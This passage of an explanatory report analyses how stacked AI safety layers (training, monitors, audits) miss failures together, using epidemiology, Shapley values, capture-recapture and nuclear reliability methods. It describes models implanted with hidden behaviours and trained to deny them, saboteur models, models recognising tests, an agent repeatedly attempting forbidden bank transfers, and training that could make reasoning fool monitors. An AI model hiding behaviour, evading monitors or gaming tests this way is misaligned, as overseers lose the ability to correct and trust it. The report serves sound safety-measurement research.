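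The dispute isn't fully settled. Post and colleagues cite a model by Stensrud and colleagues that explains the decline well with a constant ratio of 1.81 and a very uneven distribution of risk. Abrahamowicz and colleagues reply that simulations by Stensrud's group relied on medically implausible assumptions. Since the trial data fit both accounts, choosing between them depends on how much hidden variation in risk is believable, and even a tenfold difference in risk is unusual in medicine.

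The simulations also show when selection has a large effect. When fewer than 15% of participants had an event, even a hidden factor that multiplied risk by ten changed the yearly estimates by at most 18% (measured on the logarithm of the hazard ratio). When about 60% had an event and half of them carried a factor that multiplied risk by 20 or more, a harmful treatment appeared slightly protective in some years. Alignment layers that work well are closer to the second case, because a layer that removes 74% of failures changes the remaining population far more than heart disease changed this trial's population.

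### Study designs that avoid the illusion

Researchers can avoid part of the problem by comparing vaccinated people with each other. Lipsitch and colleagues consider two groups who receive the same influenza vaccine on different dates, both before the season begins. Nobody in either group can catch influenza before being vaccinated, so if protection doesn't wane, both groups lose high-risk people at the same rate, and the study will correctly find no waning.

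If protection does wane, the group vaccinated earlier loses its high-risk people faster, which hides some of the waning. Suppose that in a hypothetical trial, half of the participants have ten times the risk of the others, and vaccinating later halves the true hazard. Once 45% of participants have caught influenza, the measured hazard ratio would be 0.60 instead of 0.50. If 9% had caught it, the error would be only about 2%.

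Waning found with this design can't be an artefact of depletion, but a finding of no waning is harder to interpret. The design also needs a disease with a clear season. Using one set of influenza data, Ray and colleagues estimated that effectiveness fell by about 16% for every 28 days since vaccination when they included all vaccination dates, and by 18% a month when they included only people vaccinated before the season. Depletion evidently didn't create the waning in that case.

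A trial that controlled when people were exposed to the infection would give a more direct answer. In *A simple and powerful test of vaccine waning*, Perényi, Janvin and Stensrud (2026) describe one with four groups, which receive either the vaccine or a placebo and are deliberately exposed either early or late. Researchers would isolate the late groups until their exposure, so no high-risk people could be infected beforehand. Such trials are usually unethical. Healthy volunteers could take part more safely, but they may not resemble the people who need the vaccine.

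Janvin and Stensrud (2024), in *Quantification of Vaccine Waning as a Challenge Effect*, showed how to calculate upper and lower limits for the result of such a trial from ordinary trial data. For the BNT162b2 Covid vaccine, their estimates suggested that protection had waned after two months, but the limits were too wide to rule out constant protection.

Perényi and colleagues therefore propose a test only for whether waning occurred. For each period, researchers calculate new cases as a share of everyone originally assigned to the vaccine, then divide by the same share for the placebo. The test assumes that each person either would or wouldn't catch the disease if exposed, whenever the exposure came. A new case in the second period is then a susceptible person who was exposed in that period but not in the first. If participants don't know which injection they received, vaccination shouldn't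 affect the chance of that pattern of exposure. Without waning, the ratio of cases therefore equals the ratio of susceptible people in both periods.

For BNT162b2, the ratio roughly doubled between the two periods, which is evidence of real waning. The test showed no sign of waning in a trial of a vaccine against the stomach bacterium *Helicobacter pylori*, but the second period had only 14 cases in the placebo group and four in the vaccine group. With so few cases, the test could have missed a more than threefold rise in the ratio or a fall of more than two-thirds.

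The test's main assumption can also fail. Some vaccines lower everyone's chance of infection at each exposure without protecting anyone completely. If such a vaccine had a constant effect and many people caught the disease, the test could falsely show waning, because the vaccinated group would have more people left to infect.

Developers of AI systems can often run something like the four-group trial. If they save the original model and its failures, they can test each layer on an untouched copy, then on the residual left by earlier layers, and compare the results.

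### How to share credit between layers

Even with perfect measurements, a developer has to decide how much of a stack's total effect to attribute to each layer. In the running example, the three layers together remove 85.3% of the original failures. Adding up what each removes alone gives 222%, because the layers catch many of the same failures and the sum counts those more than once. Adding up what the stack would lose if each layer were taken away on its own gives only 7%, because the other two would catch most of the failures the missing layer had caught.

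Epidemiologists have the same difficulty when several risk factors contribute to a disease. The attributable fraction of a risk factor is the share of cases that would not occur if the factor were absent. If a case needs two factors, removing either would prevent it, so the case counts toward both fractions and the fractions can add up to more than 100%. Eide and Gefeller dealt with this in *Sequential and average attributable fractions as aids in the selection of preventive strategies* (1995). A sequential attributable fraction is the further share of the original cases that disappears when one factor is removed after certain others.

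For alignment layers, write v(S) for the share of original failures that a set of layers S removes. The sequential fraction for layer k, added after S, is:

v(S and k together) − v(S)

These fractions add up to the total effect in any order, but each layer's fraction depends on its position. Averaging a layer's fraction over all orders removes this dependence. The result is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the gains of cooperation among players in a game. In the running example, each layer comes first, second and third equally often, so its average is (74.0 + 9.0 + 2.3)/3, or 28.4 percentage points.

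| Way of measuring one layer | Effect of each layer (percentage points) | Sum over three layers |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 74.0 | 222.0 |
| Added last | 2.3 | 7.0 |
| Averaged over all orders | 28.4 | 85.3 |

The averaged figure is reasonable for sharing credit, for instance when a developer reports how much each team contributed, but it is a poor basis for deciding which layers to use, as an example with unlike layers shows. If the developer keeps two of the original layers, A and B, but replaces the third with a specialist layer, C, which misses 90% of the easy failures and only 10% of the hard ones, the three together remove 97.7% of the failures.

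| Layer | Alone | Added last | Averaged over all orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 74.0 | 6.7 | 39.2 |
| B | 74.0 | 6.7 | 39.2 |
| C | 26.0 | 14.7 | 19.2 |

C has the lowest effect alone and the lowest averaged effect, but it is the worst layer to lose. Removing C raises the share of failures that get through from 2.3% to 17.0%, while removing either A or B raises it to only 9.0%. A developer who has only A and can add one more layer should also prefer C, which would remove another 17.0% of the original failures, compared with 9.0% for B, even though B does better than C in the separate tests.

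A developer deciding whether to add a layer needs to know its effect on top of the layers already in place. When deciding whether to drop one, the developer needs to know how much worse the full stack performs without it. A layer's effect on its own matters if the others might be switched off or bypassed together.

The averaged figure also depends on which layers are in the stack. With only two of the identical layers, each would get credit for 41.5 points. Adding the third lowers each layer's credit to 28.4 points, although the first two work exactly as before. If training changes the failures it leaves behind, v(S) also depends on the order of the layers.

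### Dropping several layers at once

The loss measured by removing one layer applies only if the other layers stay in place. Suppose a developer with the three identical layers wants to cut costs by dropping any layer that contributes less than three percentage points to the full stack. Three teams each test the stack without their own layer, and each finds that the share of failures getting through rises from 14.7% to 17.0%. That is a loss of 2.3 points, so all three layers qualify for removal.

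Dropping two layers lets 26% of failures through, and dropping all three lets 100% through. If the developer adds up the losses from dropping each layer alone, the estimates are 19.3% and 21.7%. Each team's layer seemed dispensable only because the other two were still in place.

The developer could avoid this by removing one layer and then measuring the others again. Each of the remaining two then contributes 9.0 points, so neither meets the rule for removal. The same caution applies to a layer that adds nothing to a stack, such as the extra rules Yang tested. That layer is redundant while the others are present, but it could catch many failures if they were removed.

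## How to measure what a further layer removes

A developer who is thinking of adding a layer C to an existing stack S needs to know C's conditional miss rate, the share of failures that C leaves in place among those that S has already missed. If J stands for the joint miss rate, this is:

J(S and C) / J(S)

For the third layer in the running example, this is 1,466/1,700, or 86%, compared with 26% when the layer is tested alone.

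The developer can measure the conditional miss rate by testing C on failures that got past S, or by building the stack with and without C. A third method, from ecology, uses the number of animals caught twice to estimate how many were never caught. Software engineers have applied it to bugs, but it fails when some bugs are much harder to find than others.

### Testing the layer on survivors

The most direct method is to collect failures, apply the earlier layers, and run the new layer on the failures that remain. If an earlier layer is a training stage, the new layer has to run on the trained model, so the result includes any change that training made to the remaining failures.

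The main difficulty is finding enough survivors. To estimate a miss rate c to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, the developer needs about this many:

1.96² × c(1 − c) / d²

Measuring a rate of 86% to within 5 percentage points takes 185 failures that survive the first two layers. Only 17% of failures do, so the developer must start with about 1,100. This number rises as the first two layers improve. If they let through only 1% of failures, the developer would need to start with 18,500 for the same precision.

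A much smaller test can show that the separate miss rate is badly wrong. Suppose the developer has ten survivors, which takes about 60 original failures. If the third layer's conditional miss rate were the same as its separate rate of 26%, it would miss six or more of the ten only about 2% of the time. At the true rate of 86%, it would do so 99% of the time.

Yang's test of gates for AI agents shows how few harmful actions can be left for measuring a further layer. The test began with 560 harmful actions. If requests for human review count as catches, each group of three judges that included GPT-5.5 let through only five, and the rules caught three of those. The 95% interval for the rules' conditional miss rate therefore runs from about 5% to 85%. If requests for review count as misses, the same groups let through 19 to 25 actions each, and the rules caught 17 to 22 of them. Even if a layer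 catches all 20 actions that get past the earlier layers, its conditional miss rate could be as high as 14%.

The formula for sample size is also valid only if the survivors are independent cases. If the 185 survivors are 37 attacks, each reworded five times, and outcomes for rewordings of the same attack have a correlation of 0.5, they carry about as much information as 62 independent cases. The margin of error then widens from 5 points to nearly 9.

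Some survivors would also disappear without any new layer, because a model doesn't always give the same answer twice. By Alotaibi and Ahmed's figures, about a tenth of their unprotected model's failures would not recur on a second run, so a useless layer would seem to remove about a tenth of them. The developer can correct for this by also rerunning the survivors without the new layer and comparing how many disappear in each case.

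Developers will want to use the survivors to improve the new layer, since these are the cases it needs to catch. But a layer tuned on one set of survivors will do better on that set than on others, so developers should reserve some for the final test.

### Building every combination

A factorial design tests every combination of layers. Three layers need eight arms: one with no layers, three with one layer, three with two, and one with all three.

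This takes little compute for monitors. Yang ran every gate on every action, and could then work out from one set of verdicts what any combination would have let through. Training stages take more compute because each combination produces a different model. If the order of the stages is fixed, the developer can reuse intermediate models, for example by applying stage B to a model already trained with stage A. Three stages then take seven training runs, five take 31 and ten take 1,023. Testing every order as well takes 15 runs for three stages and 325 for five.

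This design takes little compute on small models. Chen and colleagues gave each of their training methods about 30 minutes on one H200, a high-end AI chip, for models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. At that rate, seven runs with three random seeds each would take ten and a half chip-hours, plus testing. The largest models need far more compute for a single stage, so their developers would have to run most of the design on smaller versions and hope that the results carry over.

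A developer deciding only whether to add C needs just two of the arms, S alone and S with C. The other arms matter for decisions such as dropping two layers at once, and their results can't be worked out from tests of single layers and pairs. In the running example, each pair leaves 17.0% of failures, which is 2.5 times the naive product. Someone who took the naive product for three layers and multiplied it by 2.5 three times, once for each pair, would predict that 28% of failures get through all three layers, which is more than get through any two. The true figure is 14.7%.

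The full design can also help separate selection from induced resistance, if every arm uses the same prompts. In the earlier example, training stage A hardens half of its easy survivors. There, 1,700 failures survive both layers if A and B act on separate copies of the original model, and 2,020 survive if B acts on the model that A has trained. The extra 320 survive because A made them harder to remove. Training created any failures that appear only in the trained models and never in repeated runs of the original.

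### Estimating failures that two detectors both missed

Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, explain how biologists count animals they can't see. They catch some animals, mark them, release them, and later catch a second batch. If half of the second batch have marks, the first batch was probably about half of the population. With n₁ animals in the first batch, n₂ in the second and m in both, the estimated population is:

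n₁ × n₂ / m

Two people who inspect the same document for defects can use the same formula. Each defect that both find counts as a recapture. In 1972, Mills proposed a version for software in which testers plant artificial defects and see what share they find. In 1973, Basin replaced the planted defects with those found by a first tester.

The formula assumes that every animal, or every defect, is equally easy to find. When some are harder to find than others, it can underestimate how many remain. Scaled down to 1,000 failures, the running example has 800 easy ones, which each detector finds 90% of the time, and 200 hard ones, which each detector finds 10% of the time. Two detectors find 740 failures each, including 650 that both find, so the formula estimates a total of 842. Together they have found 830 different failures, which leaves an estimated remainder of about 12, compared with the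 true remainder of 170.

The estimate is far too low because 648 of the 650 failures that both detectors found are easy, so the calculation reveals little about the hard ones. It also puts each detector's miss rate at 12% instead of 26%. Multiplying 12% by 12% by the estimated total of 842 gives the estimate of 12 unfound failures. The method is therefore based on the assumption that the detectors miss failures independently, which is what the developer needed to check.

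The estimated total is too low if the covariance between the two detectors' difficulties is positive, and too high if it is negative. In the second program of the railway experiment by Littlewood and colleagues, checking and testing tended to miss different faults. On average, one checker would find 56% of the faults and one tester 51%, with 25% found by both. The formula would overestimate the number of faults by about 15%.

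Running the detectors one after the other doesn't solve the problem. Ecologists can also estimate a population by removing the animals they catch and measuring how fast the catch falls. In the example, the first detector would catch 740 failures and the second would catch 90 of those left. The usual formula for two catches divides the square of the first by the first minus the second, which gives 842 again.

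Briand and colleagues tested several versions of capture-recapture on inspections of requirements documents, using 15 to 29 known defects per document and inspectors from NASA. The versions mostly underestimated the number of defects, and none was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. Briand's group recommends a version that allows some defects to be harder to find than others. Even the most flexible version they tried assumes that a better inspector is better at finding every kind of defect, which wouldn't suit a stack that combines pattern-matching rules with language-model judges. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam also report underestimates, which they correct with a factor based on past inspections. Developers could make this correction for AI failures only if they had past cases where they eventually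 learned the true number.

### Chao's lower bound

The statistician Anne Chao proposed an estimator that allows for unequal difficulty by treating its answer as a minimum. Suppose t detectors examine the same failures, exactly one detector finds Q₁ of them, and exactly two find Q₂. The estimated number that no detector found is:

((t − 1) / t) × Q₁² / (2 × Q₂)

Failures that only one detector found are the best available evidence about those that none found. If all failures are equally easy to find, the formula is right on average. If some are harder to find than others, its estimate is too low, because the failures found once or twice are on average easier to find than those never found. *STADS* (2018), which treats software testing as a search for new species, notes that even then the estimate is unbiased if the failures found once and those never found are about equally hard to find.

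The running example shows how many detectors this can take.

| Detectors | Failures still unfound | Chao's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 170 | 12 |
| 3 | 147 | 8 |
| 5 | 118 | 83 |
| 10 | 70 | 70 |

With two or three detectors, many of the failures found once or twice are easy ones that the other detectors happened to miss, so the estimate is far too low. With ten, at least three detectors find nearly every easy failure, so the failures found once or twice are almost all hard, like those still unfound, and the estimate is correct. The example is favourable because all hard failures are equally hard. Adding another 50 failures that no detector could find would not change any of the estimates.

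The estimate is a lower bound only if the detectors act independently on each failure and tend to catch the same kinds of failure. Detectors that specialise in different kinds will catch fewer failures in common, so the estimate can be too high.

No published study seems to use Chao's estimator to count the failures missed by red-teaming (attacking a model to find its failures). *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) reports six measures of a red-teaming system, including how quickly it finds failures and how new they are, but none estimates what remains unfound. Related methods have been used elsewhere in machine learning. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) estimates how much a model knows but hasn't yet expressed, and *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) estimates how often a deployed system will meet situations for which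 it has too little data.

The second of these uses builds on the Good-Turing method, which estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind. The basic estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations. If red-teamers have made 1,000 successful attacks, and 40 kinds of attack succeeded only once, the chance that their next success will be of a new kind is about 4%. The estimate holds only while they keep attacking in the same way.

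The number of kinds of attack not yet found is a different quantity and much harder to estimate. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (2026) applies several estimators to 15 answers that a language model gave to one question. Chao's estimator overestimated the number of new meanings that further answers would contain, because it includes every meaning that could ever appear, however rare. Red-teamers would also have to decide when two attacks are of the same kind, and both estimates depend on that choice.

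### What audits of implanted behaviours show

For alignment audits, the natural unit is a whole model, and developers don't have 1,100 misaligned models to test on. They can make some by training models to misbehave. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of auditing tools on such models. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 copies of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They trained half of the copies on example conversations and half on documents describing the behaviour. They also trained every copy not to admit to its behaviour.

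An AI agent then audited every copy 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. An audit succeeded if one of the agent's ten guesses described the implanted behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The success rate rose to 58.0% with the best tool, which used a second model to write varied fragments of text for the audited model to continue.

These figures show a selection effect. The best tool succeeded in about 85% of audits of the models that had learned from documents, which implies a success rate of about 31% for those that had learned from conversations. The second group made up half of the models at the start but would make up 82% of those that got past one audit. Two independent audits with this tool would therefore miss at least 25% of the models, rather than the 18% found by multiplying the average miss rate by itself. The true figure is probably higher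 than 25%, because the calculation ignores differences in difficulty within each group.

The published counts allow only a small comparison between different tools. Petri, an automated auditing system, helped the agent recognise a model that defers to users' mistakes in 41 of 64 audits, compared with 17 of 64 using chat alone. Chat alone did better on a model that cares strongly about animal welfare, with 60 of 64 compared with 37 for Petri. Across these two behaviours, one audit of each type would miss 14.5% of cases, slightly less than the 15.6% given by the naive product of the tools' average miss rates. Sheshadri and colleagues chose these behaviours to show that the tools differ, so results for the other twelve may well be different. They have released the models, so other researchers could compare the tools model by model.

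Fifty-six models is also a small sample for measuring what a third layer removes. If 17% got past the first two layers, fewer than ten would be left for testing the third, and some of those would share a behaviour.

### Whether implanted failures resemble natural ones

A conditional miss rate measured on implanted failures applies to natural ones only if both have a similar mix of easy and hard cases. The same problem arises in software testing, where Briand and colleagues cite a 1980s argument by Musa and others that planted bugs are much easier to find than real ones.

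The same may be true of AI models. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model, so auditors may find implanted behaviours more easily than ones that emerge on their own. Detection also depends heavily on how the behaviours are implanted. Before being trained not to confess, models that had learned from documents confessed in about 51% of tests, and those that had learned from conversations confessed in about 9%. Across all tools, the average success rate was 51.3% for the easiest combination of training methods and 22.2% for the hardest, although both used the same 14 behaviours.

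Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found in *How to train your model organism* that implanting a behaviour can also make it harder to find. They examined 80 small models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule, and found that this training had damaged the models' ability to chat and reason normally. They then implanted the same rules with a gentler training method. One tool, which reads likely words from a model's internal activity, tended to improve most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. This is a correlation, but it suggests that an audit can fail on an implanted model because the model is damaged rather than because its behaviour is well hidden.

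More realistic tests reduce the gap. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) starts each audit from a real coding session and has an automated auditor continue it, so the auditor doesn't have to invent a convincing situation. These audits still find only failures that the auditor can provoke and recognise.

### The failures missing from every test set

A test set contains only failures that someone found or planted. If developers found them with a method that resembles their layers, the set will contain too few hard failures, and even a well-run test on the failures that survive the earlier layers will underestimate the miss rate.

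Suppose the developer in the running example doesn't know about all 10,000 failures and builds a test set by searching for them. If the search, like the layers, finds 90% of the easy failures and 10% of the hard ones, the test set will have 7,200 easy failures and only 200 hard ones.

| | All 10,000 failures | The 7,400 in the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate of one layer | 26% | 12% |
| Conditional miss rate of the third layer | 86% | 65% |
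| Joint miss rate of three layers | 14.7% | 2.1% |

The developer would test all three layers together, on the right survivors and without assuming independence, and still estimate the joint miss rate at a seventh of its true value. The search had already acted as an extra layer, and it kept the hard failures out of the test instead of the easy ones.

To avoid this, developers need to collect failures from sources that work differently from their layers, such as user reports, incidents after release, or close human review of a random sample of ordinary use. They can also re-audit an old model with newer methods. For some of the NASA documents that Briand and colleagues used, the known defects had been found in later stages of development, but even those lists leave out defects that nobody ever found.

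### When a late layer finds nothing

If the last layer in a stack finds no failures, the earlier layers may have removed them all, or some may remain that the last layer can't detect.

How strongly a clean result suggests that no failures remain depends on the layer's conditional miss rate. Suppose ten failures remain after two layers of the running example. The third layer's conditional miss rate is 86%, so the chance that it misses all ten is about 23%. A developer who instead uses its separate miss rate of 26% will calculate a chance of about one in 700,000 and take a clean result as near proof that nothing is left.

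A developer can test whether a layer can find failures by giving it known ones. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, January 2026) reports such a test of Anthropic's audit. A person working with an automated agent identified all three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage it, and raised no alarm about two harmless ones. The saboteurs were not trained to hide what they did, so the test shows only that the audit can catch open sabotage. With only three saboteurs, a perfect score is also compatible with a miss rate as high as 63%.

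A late layer should be tested on known failures that have already got past the earlier layers. Catching planted failures that every other layer also catches does not show that it can detect the failures that remain.

A search that works on a different principle gives better evidence than repeating the same search. One behaviour in AuditBench was giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic while treating everyone else normally. The auditing agent rarely found it through chat alone, and none of the tools for inspecting the model's internals helped. But when the agent had the model write the user's side of conversations, the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then found the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of one model and 14 of 16 of another. Without that tool, a developer would have had several audits in a row with no findings, even though every model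 audited had the behaviour.

A clean result may also mean that the model behaved well because it recognised a test. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes making automated audits more realistic by having the auditor draft several versions of each step and revise them using feedback from a copy of the audited model. This reduced how often four recent models said they suspected a test. If failures appear in the more realistic test, the earlier clean result was misleading, but if none appear, the model may be safe or may still have recognised the test.

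The measured effect of a further layer also depends on whether the developer counts attempts or only completed harm. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) gave older open models control of a simulated bank account with a limit of $1,000 per transfer. On requests that involved some arithmetic, Llama 3.1 tried to make a forbidden transfer 82% of the time while the software was blocking such transfers. A later check that counted only completed transfers would have missed these attempts, although the model would keep making them if the block failed.

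None of these tests can rule out failures that every existing method misses. Developers can reduce that uncertainty later if they save each model with its clean results. When a new method appears, they can run it on the old models and see how many of those results were wrong.

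## Using the effect in a risk model or safety case

A risk model estimates how likely and how large a harm is by putting numbers on the events that lead to it. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Anyone who writes either for an AI system has to combine several steps or safeguards, and so must decide how often they fail together. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which is based partly on a workshop with 22 experts, reports that most current risk models assume independence and that this is rarely justified.

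### Independence in models of cyber attacks

SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, has built nine quantitative models of cyber attacks in which the attackers use AI. Each model covers one scenario, such as attackers of a certain skill level using ransomware against a small company. It calculates expected yearly damage by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per successful attempt. The modellers split the chance of success into steps, such as getting into the network and moving from one machine to the next. Cybersecurity experts estimated these values for one scenario, and the modellers used language models to estimate the rest. They drew many random samples from the estimates to get a range for the yearly damage.

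*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) represents each scenario as a Bayesian network, a diagram of which quantities depend on which others. Such a network can include links between any two quantities, but SaferAI's modellers treat all the estimated parameters as independent, which they acknowledge is a limiting assumption.

The same arithmetic applies to an attack that has to succeed at several steps as to a failure that has to get past several layers. Suppose an attack has five steps, and experts can't tell whether AI will help attackers a lot or a little. Each step succeeds 60% of the time in the first case and 20% in the second, and the experts think the two cases equally likely. If the modeller treats the uncertainty about each step as separate, the attack succeeds 1.0% of the time on average. If AI helps a lot at every step or a little at every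 step, the average is 3.9%. Jackson and colleagues expect the steps to be linked in this way, because an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at avoiding detection.

SaferAI's modellers could link the parameters with copulas, functions that combine separate distributions into a joint one. They haven't done so because experts would have to estimate the strength of each link, and poor estimates might make the model worse. Jackson and colleagues, some of whom work at SaferAI, point out that five parameters form ten pairs to consider, and ten parameters form 45. The experts' time is already a constraint, since getting human estimates for a single scenario took eight weeks and cost about $10,000.

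Critics reply that independence matters less than including everything that could greatly change the total, such as attackers putting more effort into attacks that pay well, or defenders spending more as their losses grow. They would rather ask experts to estimate the yearly damage directly, because experts can take such effects into account. They argue that if experts agree on every narrow question but disagree about the total, the model doesn't show their disagreement. SaferAI's modellers answer that experts find narrow questions easier, and that each expert imagines a different scenario when asked a broad one. They would like to try both approaches and compare the results.

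SaferAI is working on a more qualitative approach for loss of control, where an AI system escapes human oversight. There are no past cases to take numbers from.

The critics may be right about cyber attacks, but ignoring dependence can easily be the largest error when estimating the risk from a stack of alignment layers. In the running example, it makes the estimate eight times too low. Their preference for asking about the total still applies, because a developer who can test the whole stack together doesn't need to multiply estimates for the separate layers.

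### How developers combine their safeguards

AI developers typically use several mitigations as complementary layers of protection, according to the *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Developers relied on this idea in the reports and proposals they published in 2026, but they mostly described it in words rather than multiplying miss rates.

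In September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers write structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard. The guidelines cover alignment training, containment (keeping the model inside a closed sandbox) and monitoring, as The Indian Express reported in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (2026).

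One of OpenAI's guidelines is meant to prevent alignment training from weakening monitoring. Monitors often read a model's written reasoning, so OpenAI advises against showing it to the automated graders used in training. Otherwise training might reward reasoning that looks harmless, and the failures that survived would be harder for the monitor to catch. No estimate based on separate miss rates would include this effect, which is a form of induced resistance.

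Bu Shuqing (2026), in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on the proposal, describes another useful rule. A second staff member must look for holes in the safety case and write a dissenting report with a separate estimate of the risk. The training team then has to respond. This review would be a natural place to address dependence between safeguards, by asking the reviewer which failures could get past all of them together.

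OpenAI described its approach in more detail in November, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment, and more on alignment and system-level controls after release. At each stage, it judges whether the combined protections are sufficient. The company summarizes the principle as "If one layer fails, others help prevent harm". That is true of any stack whose layers don't all fail in the same cases, so it isn't a claim that the layers fail independently. It also gives no indication of how much the other layers help.

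Anthropic's argument is closer to a calculation. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers three threats, of which misalignment is the most formalised, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026). Anthropic divides misalignment into types and treats the risk from each as a product of three terms. The terms can be multiplied without assuming independence if each is judged on the assumption that the earlier events have happened. Anthropic's headline claims are partly conditional in this way, because they give different mitigation ratings for different types of misalignment instead of a single rating for all. Anthropic rates catastrophic harm as "likely to be mitigated" if the misalignment is known or appears only in certain contexts, but only "somewhat likely to be mitigated" if it is unknown and pervasive.

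Claims in a safety case can also be dependent because they rely on similar evidence. Anthropic uses four narrower claims, each that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", to support its conclusion that such misalignment is "very unlikely". One claim relies on experience with earlier models and another on the alignment assessment of the current ones. If a model could hide its misalignment from such assessments, earlier models could have done so too, and the two claims would support the conclusion much less than two unrelated ones. Anthropic lists a related limitation, that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

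METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. This kind of review can check the argument, but it can't supply a missing conditional miss rate.

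### Bounds

A developer who knows only the layers' separate miss rates can still put limits on the joint miss rate. If three layers each miss 26% of failures, the joint rate can be anywhere from 0% to 26%. It is 26% if all three miss exactly the same failures, and 0% if no failure gets past all three, which is possible because each layer misses such a small share. If the layers have different miss rates, the upper limit is the lowest of those rates.

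Testing the layers in pairs narrows the range. In the running example, each pair jointly misses 17.0% of failures, so all three together can't miss more than that. They also can't miss less than 8%. The first layer misses 26%, and the second and third each catch 9 percentage points of that, so even if they catch entirely different failures, 8 points remain. The true figure is 14.7%.

These limits hold regardless of why the layers fail, provided that each miss rate is correct for the original failures and no layer changes the failures it leaves behind. If the first layer is a training stage that creates new failures, the upper limit no longer holds. A biased test set can also make the upper limit too low. The developer who built a test set by searching for failures would calculate an upper limit of 12%, below the true joint miss rate of 14.7%.

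The range is often too wide to be useful. The upper limit is suitable for deciding whether a risk stays below a threshold, where Jackson and colleagues say conservative assumptions may be necessary. It is a poor guide for choosing between safeguards, because adding a layer that is worse than the best existing one never lowers it.

### Dependence levels from nuclear safety

Nuclear engineers faced a similar problem when one operator checked another's work. Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis with Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (1983) addresses it with a method called THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction). An analyst judges how closely two tasks are linked, for example by asking whether the same person does both and how soon one follows the other. The analyst then picks one of five levels of dependence, each with a formula for the chance of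 failing the second task after failing the first.

In the table, m is the miss rate of a layer used alone, here 26%. The last column assumes three layers, with the same dependence between each consecutive pair.

| Dependence | Formula | Conditional miss rate | Joint miss rate of three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | m | 26% | 1.8% |
| Low | (1 + 19m) / 20 | 30% | 2.3% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6m) / 7 | 37% | 3.5% |
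| High | (1 + m) / 2 | 63% | 10.3% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 26% |

The second layer in the running example has a conditional miss rate of 65%, which is close to high dependence. The third layer's rate is 86%, so the dependence level should rise along the sequence. An analyst who keeps the level at high for the third layer will estimate a joint miss rate of 10.3% instead of 14.7%.

Yang's results for gates on AI agents show how dependence levels could be set from data. Opus missed 10.5% of actions on its own but about half of those that Haiku had missed. From that base rate, moderate dependence gives 23% and high dependence gives 55%, so high dependence fits better. Opus missed about 9% of the actions that the rule layer had missed, which fits zero dependence. An analyst could reasonably start with high dependence for two language-model judges and a lower but nonzero level for a rule and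 a judge, because Yang observed too few joint misses to justify assuming zero.

The method is easy to use, and it stops people from multiplying very small numbers without thinking. With a miss rate of 1%, even low dependence gives a conditional miss rate of 6%. But Swain and Guttmann chose the formulas for people working in nuclear plants, and AI safeguards may not fall near the same values. The levels also leave out negative dependence, which appeared in one of the railway programs.

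### Common causes and untouched failures

Another tool from nuclear engineering is the beta factor, which Karl Fleming introduced in the 1970s for duplicate pieces of equipment. It assumes that a share β of each component's failures comes from causes that disable all the components together, such as a flood, and that the rest are independent. For n layers with the same miss rate m, the joint miss rate is approximately:

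βm + ((1 − β)m)ⁿ

If three layers each miss 26% of cases and β is 10%, all three miss the same case about 3.9% of the time. A β of around 10% is common for hardware but looks too low for similar AI safeguards. Yang's figures for Haiku and Opus imply a β of about 47%.

The first term of the formula doesn't shrink as the developer adds layers. The beta factor therefore assumes that some failures will get past every layer, which can make it too pessimistic. To match the 17.0% that two layers miss in the running example, β has to be about 0.62. The formula then gives 16% for both three layers and ten. The true figures are 14.7% and 7.0%, because each layer has a 10% chance of catching even a hard failure.

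The formula can also be too optimistic about improvements. If a developer halves a layer's miss rate and keeps β the same, the predicted rate of common failures halves too. But if the improved layer only catches more of the easy failures, all the common ones remain. Yang's extra cloud rules cut the rule layer's miss rate by a fifth without reducing the number of failures that both it and GPT-5.5 missed.

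To avoid this, the developer can set the floor directly, as a share f of the original failures that no layer can catch, and leave it unchanged when a layer improves. But f is hard to choose. If the stack catches all of 300 failures, f could still be as high as 1%, and that limit applies only to failures like those 300. For failures that nobody has found, the developer has to choose f by judgement. In a long stack, the result depends almost entirely on f, so the developer should report f separately rather than only as part of a calculation that looks precise.

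### A layer that may be perfect

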